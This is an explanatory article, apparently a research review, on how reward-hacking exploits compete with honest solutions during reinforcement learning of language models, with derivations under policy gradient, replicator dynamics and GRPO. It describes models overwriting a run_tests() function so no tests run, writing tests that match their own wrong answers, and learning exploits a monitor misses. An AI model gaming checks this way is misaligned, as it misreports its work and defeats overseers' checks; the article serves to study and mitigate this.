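# Honest solutions and exploits competing within one model during reinforcement learning

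## Background: one model, two ways to earn the same reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a method for training language models on tasks whose results a program can check, mainly mathematics and coding. The model writes several responses to each task, the program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Some responses pass the checks without doing what the task required, which researchers call reward hacking. During training, one model may produce both genuine solutions and hacks. The mix shifts from step to step, and either kind can displace the other.

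### One prompt, three responses

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. In one prompt, the model must find the median of two sorted arrays in time that grows only with the logarithm of their combined length, and is told that its solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()".

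Suppose the model answers this prompt three times. The first response is a working binary search. The second contains a method that returns the wrong number, followed by an empty function named run_tests(). This function replaces the environment's own test function of the same name, so no tests run and nothing fails. The third response is a binary search with an off-by-one error, and it fails the real tests. The environment gives a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, so the first two responses each earn 3.5 and the third earns 0.5.

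A model in this setting is a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Each response sampled during training is a *rollout* (where a task takes many steps, a rollout is one complete attempt). The *verifier* is the automatic check, here a set of unit tests, and the *reward* is the number a rollout receives. An *honest solution* passes the verifier by doing the intended task, while an *exploit*, which many researchers call a "hack", passes without doing it. "Honest" describes only the response, not the model's motives.

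Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the tests during training, without anyone prompting or fine-tuning it to do so. Some of its replacement functions returned immediately, some printed the test values without comparing them to anything, and some checked only the worked examples from the problem statement. Others contained wrong tests that matched the model's own wrong answer.

### How a reward changes the policy

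Most RLVR algorithms build on the policy gradient, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters so that its average reward rises. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, give it in this form for whole responses:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, J for the average reward, x for a prompt and y for a rollout from the policy π. R is the reward and b is a baseline, ideally the average reward that the current policy earns on that prompt. The difference R − b is the *advantage*. For each rollout, the update moves the parameters in the direction that raises the rollout's log-probability, in proportion to its advantage. A negative advantage reverses the direction. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update,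 but it makes individual updates less noisy.

Wong and colleagues drew sixteen rollouts per prompt, and their model began with a success rate of about 20%. A hypothetical group in line with those figures might contain three honest solutions, one exploit and twelve failures that compile. The mean reward is 1.25, so each of the four passing rollouts has an advantage of +2.25 and each failure has −0.75. The update therefore reinforces the exploit as strongly as each honest solution.

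The honest solutions still receive three times the total push because there are three of them. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, show that in an idealised policy with one adjustable score per response, each score moves in proportion to the response's current probability times its reward minus the average reward. When two responses earn the same reward, the more probable one therefore has its score changed more.

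### Why the reward cannot separate them

A verifier reduces a whole program to one number. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of a unit-test reward that writes the model's code and the tests into a temporary folder, runs them, and returns 1.0 if the process exits with code zero and 0.0 otherwise. A correct program earns 1.0, but so does any other code that forces the process to exit cleanly. The reward used in the update therefore doesn't distinguish between them.

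*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) makes the point formally. With a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, training maximises the probability of acceptance, regardless of how the accepted responses split between correct ones and exploits. The paper also proves a stronger result about the complete training record, which includes every prompt, response, reward and gradient. If the verifier and everything else are held fixed, the record has the same distribution whether all accepted responses are correct or some are exploits, because the true label never enters the training loop. A monitor that relies on the record alone therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

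The theorem treats correctness as an arbitrary label. This is a strong assumption, since anyone who knows what a median is can read an overwritten test function and recognize the exploit. But the policy gradient does not use that knowledge, because it is not part of the reward.

Exploits can displace honest solutions during reinforcement learning even when both earn the same reward. Moya and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, a digit-replacement task in which the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those digits, so copying the hint was an exploit that earned the same reward as a correct response. The model first learned from demonstrations, of which 30% were correct, 30% were exploits and 40% were failures. After twenty rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's responses to test prompts,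 but only 2.2% were correct.

### Sorting by outcome and sorting by strategy

There are two ways to sort rollouts, and the theory of which behaviour wins turns on the choice between them.

The *outcome* of a response is correct, exploit or rejected. Correct responses and exploits earn the same reward by definition. The natural measure is the *exploit share*, the fraction of accepted responses that are exploits.

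This measure can mislead when it is pooled over prompts. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out in *Wrong the Same Way* that the pooled share can rise while the ratio on every prompt stays the same. For example, an easy prompt might yield 50% honest solutions and 1% exploits, and a hard prompt 1% of each. Exploits are then about 4% of all accepted responses. If training removes all the failures without changing either prompt's ratio, the easy prompt yields 2% exploits and the hard one 50%. The pooled share rises to 26% because the hard prompt now contributes a much larger share of the accepted responses. In the small arithmetic model that Li and colleagues studied, this effect alone added 0.057 to the pooled share, so they average the per-prompt ratios instead.

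Sorting by *strategy* groups responses by whether the policy tried to solve the problem or overwrite the tests, regardless of whether it succeeded. An attempt to solve the problem earns the full reward only when it works. Wong and colleagues put the solve rate at about 35% around the time hacking broke out. Under their reward scheme, an honest attempt then earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0, or 1.55 on average, while an overwrite that works every time earned 3.5, the same as a correct solution.

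The categories that Wong and colleagues use to label rollouts in the coding environment show how the two sortings cross:

| | Does the task | Passes without doing the task | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves run_tests() alone | Correct | Does not occur here | Incorrect |
| Redefines run_tests() | Correct, with an attempted hack | Reward hack | Attempted hack that fails even its own tests |

A program that solves the problem and also replaces the tests counts as correct by outcome but as an exploit attempt by strategy. When the tests are incomplete, an honest attempt with a bug that no test catches counts as an exploit by outcome, even though nothing in it targets the tests.

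Suppose a policy tries to overwrite the tests in 1% of rollouts and always succeeds, and makes honest attempts in the other 99%, of which a fifth pass. Exploits make up 4.8% of the accepted rollouts. Suppose the policy is then trained, with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, to the best achievable point under a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving its probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues restate the known result that, at this optimum, each response's starting probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Accepted honest solutions and exploits earn the same reward, so they share the same factor. The exploit share therefore stays at 4.8%, however weak the penalty, and training only makes failures rarer.

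Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, solve the same optimisation problem for reasoning patterns instead of individual responses. They treat a response as a choice of pattern, which then succeeds at its own fixed rate. The factor for each pattern depends on that success rate, which in the example is 1.0 for overwriting and 0.2 for honest attempts. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of overwriting rise about 3,000-fold and overwrites make up 97% of all attempts. Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as a typical strength, at which almost no honest attempts remain.

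The same mathematics therefore predicts either no change or exploits taking over, depending on whether training can make working programs more likely without also making broken ones more likely. If it can, failures become rare and the starting ratio of honest solutions to exploits stays the same. If it cannot, honest attempts keep failing at the same rate, and the policy raises its reward by switching to exploits.

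The evidence on that point comes mostly from honest methods competing with one another. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved models towards the patterns with the highest success rates, while those rates sometimes barely changed. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model two ways of solving symbolic arithmetic problems and then trained it on longer ones. Most of the gain came from matching each problem to the better-suited method, but the model also made fewer mistakes when using a well-chosen method. Treating success rates as fixed therefore looks like only a decent first approximation. In the coding environment, too, honest solutions were improving before exploits took over, with the solve rate rising from 20% to about 35%.

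Exact responses almost never recur, so we need a way to decide when two attempts use the same strategy. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) group responses by how they behave under training. Two responses belong together if reinforcing one also makes the other more likely, and if both react alike to updates on third responses. On a set of mathematics problems, the resulting groups matched recognisable solution methods. They did not study exploits, but their definition suggests why different ways of overwriting run_tests() can act as a single strategy. Reinforcing one replacement should make the others more likely, on the same problem and perhaps on many others.

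### What might decide the winner

The question, then, is what determines whether honest solutions or exploits come to dominate a policy that samples both.

Whether exploits or honest solutions win out may depend on how often the model produces each before training, since training cannot reinforce a response that never appears. Li and colleagues report that studies disagree about how much this matters. Some find that a trained model's exploits were already present in the base model, and others find that reinforcement learning amplifies a mere trace of them. An exploit can take over even if it is rare at the start. Qwen3-4B practically never overwrote the tests before training, yet on the standard problem set, exploits came to outnumber correct responses in all ten of Wong and colleagues' unmonitored runs.

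Success rates may matter more. For a policy that chooses between a good and a bad kind of response, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives an update whose direction depends only on which kind has the higher average advantage, while how evenly the two are mixed affects the speed. The update is a form of the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which a type grows in proportion to its share and its lead over the average. Harder tasks lower the success rate of honest attempts but not that of an exploit such as an empty test function. On an easier problem set, only 60% of the unmonitored runs turned to hacking.

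The remaining candidates concern the training method. Wong and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt, so a lone exploit is reinforced more strongly when the other rollouts fail than when they succeed. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, an update on one prompt can also change its behaviour on the rest. That could favour a trick that works everywhere over a program that solves one problem, though Li and colleagues find that sharing parameters can also suppress an exploit that fails on most prompts.

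Penalties change the rewards directly. Wong and colleagues calculate that if a monitor with 90% accuracy reduces the reward of rollouts it flags, overwriting the tests earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt earns about 1.25, so the honest attempt now earns more. Their calculation assumes that the monitor's errors are random. Real monitors make systematic errors, and in the same experiments the model learned to produce exploits of the kind the monitor missed.

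## Theory: how policy gradient shifts weight between strategies

In the simplest model of this competition, as in Chen and colleagues' analysis of reasoning patterns, the policy chooses among a few strategies with fixed success rates, and training changes only how often it chooses each one. If an accepted solution earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, a strategy's average reward equals its success rate.

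The two standard ways for such a policy to increase its reward are plain gradient ascent and the replicator equation. Both end with the highest-reward strategy dominating. They differ, sometimes by a factor of a hundred or more, in how much rarity slows a strategy's growth, and they also treat strategies with equal rewards differently.

### The softmax gradient

The policy keeps one adjustable number for each strategy, its *logit* $z_i$, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

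$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities alone, so only the differences between logits matter. If strategy $i$ earns $r_i$ on average, the policy as a whole earns

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \sum_j p_j r_j$$

Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to the effect that a small increase in it would have on $r_{\text{mean}}$. Raising $z_i$ makes strategy $i$ more likely, at a rate of $p_i(1-p_i)$. The probabilities must still add up to 1, so every other strategy $j$ becomes less likely, at a rate of $p_i p_j$. Multiplying each change by the reward of the strategy concerned gives

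$$\frac{\partial r_{\text{mean}}}{\partial z_i} = p_i(1-p_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} p_i p_j r_j = p_i\Big(r_i - \sum_j p_j r_j\Big)$$

and therefore

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - r_{\text{mean}})$$

Here $t$ is training time, in units that absorb the learning rate. The term in brackets is the strategy's average advantage. The $p_i$ in front comes from sampling, because when a strategy appears in 1% of rollouts, only that 1% can reinforce it.

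This is a rule for logits, and the probabilities need one more step. A strategy's probability grows when its logit rises faster than the average logit, with the average weighted by probability. Substituting the logit rule gives the form that Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, write down for policy gradient in games:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\Big[\,p_i\,(r_i - r_{\text{mean}}) - \sum_j p_j^2\,(r_j - r_{\text{mean}})\Big]$$

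So the strategy's own probability now multiplies its advantage twice, once because the policy must sample a strategy to reinforce it, and again because a given change in a logit barely moves a probability close to zero.

### The replicator equation

Suppose each logit moved at the full advantage, without the $p_i$ in front. One of the two factors then disappears, and the probabilities follow

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - r_{\text{mean}})$$

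This is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker published in 1978. It comes from evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price started in 1973 to explain how animals' behaviour in contests evolves. In that setting, $p_i$ is the fraction of a population that belongs to type $i$, and $r_i$ is that type's fitness. The equation has no mutation term, so a type whose fraction starts at zero stays at zero.

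Economists later found that an individual learner can follow the same equation with no population and no reproduction. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, studied a learner who picks an action at random, receives a payoff between 0 and 1, and shifts probability towards that action in proportion to the payoff. After a payoff of 0.4, for instance, the learner closes 40% of the distance to choosing that action every time. Action $i$ gains $r_i(1-p_i)$ when the learner picks it, and loses $r_j p_i$ when the learner picks some other action $j$. Averaged over the learner's choices, the change is

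$$p_i\,r_i(1-p_i) - \sum_{j \neq i} p_j\,r_j\,p_i = p_i\,(r_i - r_{\text{mean}})$$

Börgers and Sarin proved that in a continuous-time limit the learning process itself, not only its average step, converges to the replicator equation. In a working-paper version, they give conditions for this result. When those conditions fail, a second effect appears alongside the replicator process. They call it "probability matching", which means choosing each option about as often as it is rewarded instead of always choosing the best.

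Policy gradient resembles the replicator equation but is not equivalent to it. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) point out in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* that the policy-gradient step on the logits has the same formula as the replicator step on the probabilities. A single policy therefore looks like a population of simple agents, each of which always plays one strategy. But the two updates behave differently because they change different quantities. For a strategy at 1%, a replicator step of 0.01 adds 0.01 to its probability, while a rise of 0.01 in its logit adds only about 0.0001.

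The replicator equation is instead the *natural-gradient* version of the same climb. Plain gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how far the logits move, while the natural gradient measures it by how much the probability distribution changes. In practice this means multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter. For a softmax policy the matrix is

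$$F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^{\top}$$

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-line proof. The plain gradient derived above equals $F$ times the vector of rewards. Multiplying it by the inverse of $F$ leaves the rewards, so each logit changes at rate $r_i$. (Strictly, $F$ has no inverse, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities the same, but for the same reason this doesn't affect how the probabilities move.) Subtracting $r_{\text{mean}}$ from every logit's rate has no effect on their movement either, and the replicator equation follows.

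*Rate or Fate?* also derives the replicator equation in a way that more closely resembles how people train language models. At each step, the policy maximises its expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy, measured by KL divergence. The solution multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta A_i}$, where $A_i$ is the advantage and $\eta$ the step size, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. As the steps shrink, this update becomes the replicator equation. Unlike in the usual KL penalty, the reference here moves along with the policy, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move.

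*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses the replicator form throughout, for the stated reason that it has a clean exponential solution. The paper calls the equation an idealised simplification, not the literal path that standard policy-gradient updates take. That seems right, but the plain-gradient rule is also an idealisation, since a language model has no separate logit for "overwrite the tests". Real training need not follow either one exactly, which is a reason to look at what each predicts.

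### Exploits against honest attempts

Two competing strategies are easiest to track through their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If H is the exploit strategy and G is honest attempts, the log-odds of H to G under softmax are the difference between their logits, $z_H - z_G$.

Under the replicator equation they change at a constant rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G} = r_H - r_G$$

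It doesn't matter how common either strategy is, or what else the policy does. Under the plain gradient it does matter:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_H}{p_G} = p_H(r_H - r_{\text{mean}}) - p_G(r_G - r_{\text{mean}})$$

When exploits and honest attempts are the only two strategies, the right-hand side simplifies to $2\,p_H\,p_G\,(r_H - r_G)$. This has the same sign as under the replicator equation, so the strategy with the higher reward still always gains. The rate now also depends on the mix of strategies, and it approaches zero as either becomes rare. *Rate or Fate?* reports the same slowdown for a choice between good and bad responses, where the probability of a bad response changes in proportion to $[p(1-p)]^2$ rather than $p(1-p)$ as in the replicator equation.

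If honest attempts succeed 40% of the time and exploits always succeed, the gap in success rates is 0.6. Under the replicator equation, the log-odds of an exploit then rise by 0.6 per unit of time. If the policy initially tries an exploit in 1% of rollouts, the log-odds start at −4.6. They take about 7.7 units of time to rise to zero, where exploits make up half of all attempts. If the initial rate is 0.1%, the log-odds start at −6.9 and take 11.5 units.

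For the plain gradient, integrating the rate above gives the waiting time from a starting probability $p$:

$$t = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.6}\left[\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{1-p} + 2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

From 1% this comes to 90 units, and from 0.1% to 844. Almost all of it comes from the $1/p$ term. Splitting the climb into stages shows where the time goes:

| Exploits as a fraction of attempts | Replicator equation | Plain gradient |
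|---|---|---|
| From 0.1% to 1% | 3.85 | 754 |
| From 1% to 10% | 4.00 | 79 |
| From 10% to 50% | 3.66 | 11 |

Under the replicator equation, a rare strategy grows at a nearly constant relative rate, so each tenfold increase takes about as long as the last. A strategy that starts ten times rarer needs one more tenfold increase. Under the plain gradient, the relative growth rate is proportional to the strategy's probability. When the exploit's probability is 1%, it grows by about 1.2% of its current value per unit of time, and when it is 0.1%, by about 0.12%. A strategy that starts out rarer therefore spends most of the run too rare to matter. Its growth is fast by the time it becomes visible, so a training curve would show a sudden rise after a long flat stretch.

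The time units of the two rules aren't comparable, because each depends on a chosen learning rate, so the twelvefold difference doesn't mean that the replicator equation trains faster. When the strategies are evenly split, the log-odds move at 0.6 per unit under the replicator equation and at 0.3 under the plain gradient. Doubling the plain gradient's learning rate would make the two speeds equal at that point and cut the 90 units to 45. The speeds would still differ at every other split, so no single conversion works. The effect of rarity can be compared, because it is a ratio of times within each rule. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% multiplies the wait by 1.5 under the replicator equation and by 9.4 under the plain gradient.

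Because exploits always pass and honest attempts usually fail, exploits outnumber honest solutions among accepted rollouts well before they make up half of all attempts. They already do so at 29% of attempts.

The plain gradient is just as slow when exploits are common. Raising their share of attempts from 90% to 99% takes another 79 units, because honest attempts are now rare and the policy seldom samples one and learns to make it less likely. Mei and colleagues prove more generally that, under the plain gradient, the gap between the policy's reward and the best available reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, and no faster. Under the replicator equation, the gap shrinks exponentially.

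Policy gradient is slow to eliminate a losing strategy, which may help honest attempts, but it is also slow to bring back a strategy that has become rare. Hennes and colleagues demonstrate this slow recovery with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by showing the same side of a coin as the opponent. Their opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. A plain softmax policy learns to play heads, which makes tails rare, and is then slow to return to tails. Its regret, the reward it lost compared with always playing tails, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even with the step size tuned for each length of game. Adding a useless third action that always forfeits makes the regret grow in direct proportion to the number of rounds. An older algorithm called Hedge, which sets each logit to the action's accumulated reward and so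 follows a discrete replicator equation, keeps its regret nearly constant in both versions.

The same applies to coding. If a model becomes able to solve a class of problems only after exploits have become dominant, the plain policy gradient will be slow to make honest attempts common again, even if they now earn more reward.

### Ties and the advantage of being common

If honest solutions and exploits receive the same reward, as they do when sorted by outcome, then $r_H - r_G$ is zero and the replicator equation leaves their ratio unchanged. The optimum under a KL penalty also preserves their initial ratio.

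The plain gradient does not treat them equally. With both rewards equal to $r$, the log-odds change at

$$(p_H - p_G)\,(r - r_{\text{mean}})$$

As long as the policy sometimes produces something worse than the tied pair, the second bracket is positive, and the more common of the two increases its lead because the policy samples and reinforces it more often. If nothing worse remains, the average reward equals $r$ and the policy stops changing.

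The effect can be large. In the earlier example, the policy overwrites the tests in 1% of rollouts and writes a working program in 19.8%. If training adjusts overwrites, working programs and failures separately, exploits stay at 4.8% of accepted responses under the replicator equation. Under the plain gradient, they drop to 0.9% by the time failures have fallen to a tenth of rollouts, and to 0.3% by the time failures have fallen to a hundredth. This happens without any penalty on exploits, because honest solutions were more common at the start. If exploits had been more common, the share of honest solutions would have shrunk instead.

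A common strategy can even gain weight faster, for a while, than a rarer one with a higher reward. Mei and colleagues illustrate this with three actions whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and two similar starting policies that both put 94% on the worst action. The "good" start gives 5% to the best action and 1% to the runner-up, and the "bad" start swaps those two numbers. From the bad start, the formula for the logits makes the runner-up's logit rise more than four times as fast as the best action's, although the runner-up has the lower reward. The best action wins in the end, but only after the runner-up has risen, and it then has to overtake the runner-up on a reward difference of only 0.1. This can't happen under the replicator equation, where a strategy with a higher reward always gains on one with a lower reward.

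When an exploit earns slightly more reward than an honest solution, a policy trained with the plain gradient may therefore shift towards honest solutions at first if most of its attempts fail outright. Someone who stopped the run early would reasonably conclude that training favored honest solutions over the exploit.

### A theorem about mixtures of policies

Barzdukas and colleagues state both effects in their Proposition 2.1. They treat a model as a mixture of several policies, each of which could answer any prompt in its own way. Policy $i$ has a weight $w_i$, computed by softmax from a set of logits. The policies themselves are fixed, so training changes only the weights. Each policy has an average reward $r_i$ over the training prompts, and the logits follow the plain gradient in continuous time. If the policies don't all have the same average reward, two things hold.

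The proposition describes two effects. In *concentration*, the weight of every component that earns less than the maximum goes to zero. In *amplification*, if two components both earn the maximum and one starts with more weight, the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller keeps rising. Concentration follows from earlier work by Mei and colleagues, while Barzdukas and colleagues believe that amplification is new.

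Their proof uses a neat change of variable. Instead of the logits, they follow the reciprocals $v_i = e^{-z_i}$, which are large for rare components and small for common ones. With $Z$ for the sum of all the $e^{z_j}$, the reciprocals obey

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = -\frac{r_i - r_{\text{mean}}}{Z}$$

The awkward factor of $w_i$ has cancelled. Two components with equal rewards now have reciprocals that change at the same speed, so the difference between them never changes. Call that difference $c$. If component $i$ is the more common of the pair, the ratio of the weights is

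$$\frac{w_i}{w_j} = \frac{v_j}{v_i} = 1 + \frac{c}{v_i}$$

Both components earn more than the average, so $v_i$ keeps falling and the ratio keeps rising. For a component that earns less than the maximum, the gap between its reciprocal and those of the best components grows. Most of the proof goes into showing that this gap grows without limit, which forces the component's weight to zero.

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether the most common of several equally good components eventually takes all the probability or only a large share. In this idealised setting it takes all of it. Advantages average to zero over the policy, so the updates to the logits always add up to zero. The sum of the logits therefore stays constant, and so does the product of the reciprocals of their exponentials. The losing components' reciprocals grow without limit, so the product of the best components' reciprocals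 must shrink to zero. Those reciprocals differ from one another by constant amounts, so only the smallest can shrink to zero, and it belongs to the component that was most common at the start. If several of the best components tie for most common at the start, they share the probability. *Rate or Fate?* finds the same winner-take-all outcome for its own update, in which the correct way of answering that was most likely at the start displaces all the other correct ways.

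The proposition implies that an exploit that earns more reward than honest work eventually wins, from any starting weight above zero. An exploit that earns the same reward as honest work loses if it starts out rarer. Barzdukas and colleagues observed selection of the higher-reward policy in practice, in small language models they fine-tuned to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob". The proposition sets no limit on how long this takes, however. In the example above, a training run that ended after 500 of the 844 units would finish with exploits still at about 0.25% of attempts.

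### Three assumptions

All of these results hold the component policies constant, but real honest attempts can improve, as they did in the runs of Wong and colleagues. The replicator equation can account for this, since it adds the current reward gap between exploits and honest attempts to the log-odds of exploiting at each moment. Exploits that start at 1% of attempts reach half once the log-odds have risen by 4.6. If the gap starts at 0.6 and halves every 5 units of time as honest attempts improve, the total rise is only 4.3, and exploits level off at about 43%. If the gap halves every 6 units, exploits pass half. Small differences in how fast a model learns the real task could therefore decide the outcome. An analysis with constant success rates cannot capture this effect.

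The derivations also use exact gradients, which average over every possible response, while real training samples only a few. With sixteen rollouts per prompt, a strategy with 1% probability appears in about 15% of groups, and one with 0.1% probability appears in fewer than 2%. In practice, a rare strategy therefore gets occasional large updates instead of the small, steady ones in the equations. *Rate or Fate?* compares this randomness to genetic drift, the chance variation in small populations, and finds that its typical size shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts. Chance can also change which strategy wins. Ianni (2011) notes that the sampled learning rule of Börgers and Sarin doesn't reliably lead players to an equilibrium action, even though every other action gives them a lower payoff. In a finite run, a rare exploit may never appear at all, regardless of what the theorem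 guarantees for infinite time.

Finally, the basic model has one prompt, and the mixture theorem extends it to many only if the policy gives each strategy the same weight on every prompt. Suppose half the problems are easy, with honest attempts succeeding 80% of the time, and half are impossible for the model. Honest attempts again succeed 40% of the time on average, and under the replicator equation a policy with one set of weights again takes 7.7 units of time to go from 1% exploits to 50%. A policy with separate weights for each kind of problem would take 4.6 units on the impossible problems and 23 on the easy ones. A neural network can respond differently to the two kinds of problem, but it uses the same parameters for both. Moya and colleagues identify leakage from correct responses to exploits as one reason exploits grow.

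## Theory: what changes when samples are scored relative to their group

The equations so far compare each strategy with the policy's exact average reward, which a training run can only estimate. GRPO, the algorithm behind Wong and colleagues' runs, makes the estimate from a group of $n$ rollouts sampled for the same prompt. A rollout with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

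where $\bar r$ is the mean reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. An exploit's advantage therefore depends on how the other rollouts for that prompt turned out.

### Advantages for passes and failures

Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and $K$ of the $n$ rollouts pass. The mean is $K/n$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{K(n-K)}/n$. A pass lies $(n-K)/n$ above the mean and a failure lies $K/n$ below it, so dividing by the standard deviation gives

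$$A_{\text{pass}} = +\sqrt{\frac{n-K}{K}}, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = -\sqrt{\frac{K}{n-K}}$$

If all the rollouts in a group pass or all fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update.

The division also cancels the scale of the reward. Rewards of 3.5 and 0.5, as in the LeetCode environment, give the same advantages as 1 and 0. In the earlier example of three honest solutions, one exploit and twelve failures, each pass now gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58.

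If one of sixteen rollouts passes through an exploit and the other fifteen fail, the exploit's advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or +3.87, and each failure's is −0.26. If fourteen of the others pass honestly and one fails, the exploit earns the same reward from the verifier, but its advantage is only +0.26, fifteen times smaller.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, derive the same pattern for the LeetCode environment. (Their figures are 3.75 and 0.25 because they use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $n-1$.) They also found evidence that groups with few passes matter in practice. Starting from a model that produced exploits in about a quarter of its rollouts, they used a stronger verifier to check a third of the passing rollouts and penalised the exploits it caught. When they checked the groups with the fewest passes first, exploits nearly vanished within about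 ten steps in all three runs. Exploits still made up 36% to 52% of rollouts late in training when they checked groups in random order.

The formula doesn't take into account why a rollout passed. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that on a question with four options, if only one rollout in the group passes, it gets an advantage of +3.87 whether it was a lucky guess or a correct derivation. They tried giving every pass a fixed advantage instead. A model with half a billion parameters then averaged 43% on four benchmarks with small sets of possible answers, against 39% with GRPO. But DAPO, a variant that discards unanimous groups and keeps the large advantages for rare passes, also averaged 43%, so the gain is weak evidence that those large advantages were the problem.

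### How honest success weakens an exploit

The table gives an exploit's average advantage in a group of sixteen rollouts, assuming the exploit always passes and the other fifteen are honest attempts. The last column leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

| Success rate of honest attempts | GRPO | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.87 | 0.94 |
| 5% | 3.10 | 0.89 |
| 20% | 1.88 | 0.75 |
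| 50% | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The advantage falls in both columns, so subtracting the group mean is enough to cause the drop. As a model gets better at the real task, its updates reinforce exploits less, even if nobody has fixed the verifier.

But honest successes never make the exploit's advantage negative, because a pass can't score below the mean of passes and failures. The advantages in a group add up to zero. In the group with fourteen honest passes, the exploit's advantage is 0.26, so the advantages of the fifteen honest attempts must add up to -0.26. The fourteen passes contribute 3.61 and the single failure contributes -3.87. The exploit therefore still gains on the honest attempts as a whole, although the honest passes together receive fourteen times its advantage.

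### Finding the exploit

An update can reinforce an exploit only if the policy samples one. If each rollout has a probability $h$ of being an exploit, a group contains at least one with probability

$$1-(1-h)^n$$

A single group of sixteen rollouts usually won't contain a rare exploit, but the LeetCode runs used sixteen groups per training step, or 256 rollouts. An exploit with a probability of 0.1% would turn up in about 23% of steps. If its probability were one in 100,000, a 200-step run would have about a 40% chance of producing it at all. Two runs with identical settings could therefore end differently because only one sampled the exploit.

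When the model can't solve a prompt and no rollout finds an exploit, every rollout in the group fails and the group provides no learning signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight rollouts would be all correct or all wrong. If a single rollout in an otherwise all-wrong group found an exploit, all of the prompt's learning signal would come from that exploit.

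Larger groups are more likely to contain a rare exploit, and they also give the only passing sample in a group a larger advantage, $\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.94 in a group of sixty-four. Both effects apply equally to a rare honest solution. A little evidence on group size comes from a translation task with two rewards. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reports that enlarging GRPO's groups from two to six raised a readability score from 0.77 to 0.87 while a measure of translation quality fell from 0.67 to 0.64.

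The large advantages for rare passes also let rare strategies grow sooner than they would under the plain gradient. On a prompt where honest attempts always fail, and in the limit of very large groups, an exploit that starts at 0.1% of attempts takes 3.2 times as long to reach half of all attempts as one that starts at 1%. The factor was 9.4 for the plain gradient and 1.5 for the replicator equation. With sixteen rollouts per group, the advantage cannot exceed 3.87, so an exploit much rarer than one in sixteen again grows as it would under the plain gradient, but nearly four times as fast.

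### A verifier that makes random mistakes

*Rate or Fate?* applies group scoring to an imperfect verifier. The model sorts the responses to one prompt into correct and incorrect kinds and tracks $p$, the total probability of the incorrect ones. The verifier accepts a correct response with probability TPR, the true-positive rate, and an incorrect one with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. Their difference is

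$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

A perfect verifier has a $J$ of 1, and one that ignores correctness has a $J$ of 0. Under group scoring, a correct response's expected advantage exceeds an incorrect one's by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward. Inserting this gap into the softmax gradient gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{J}{\sigma}\,C\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

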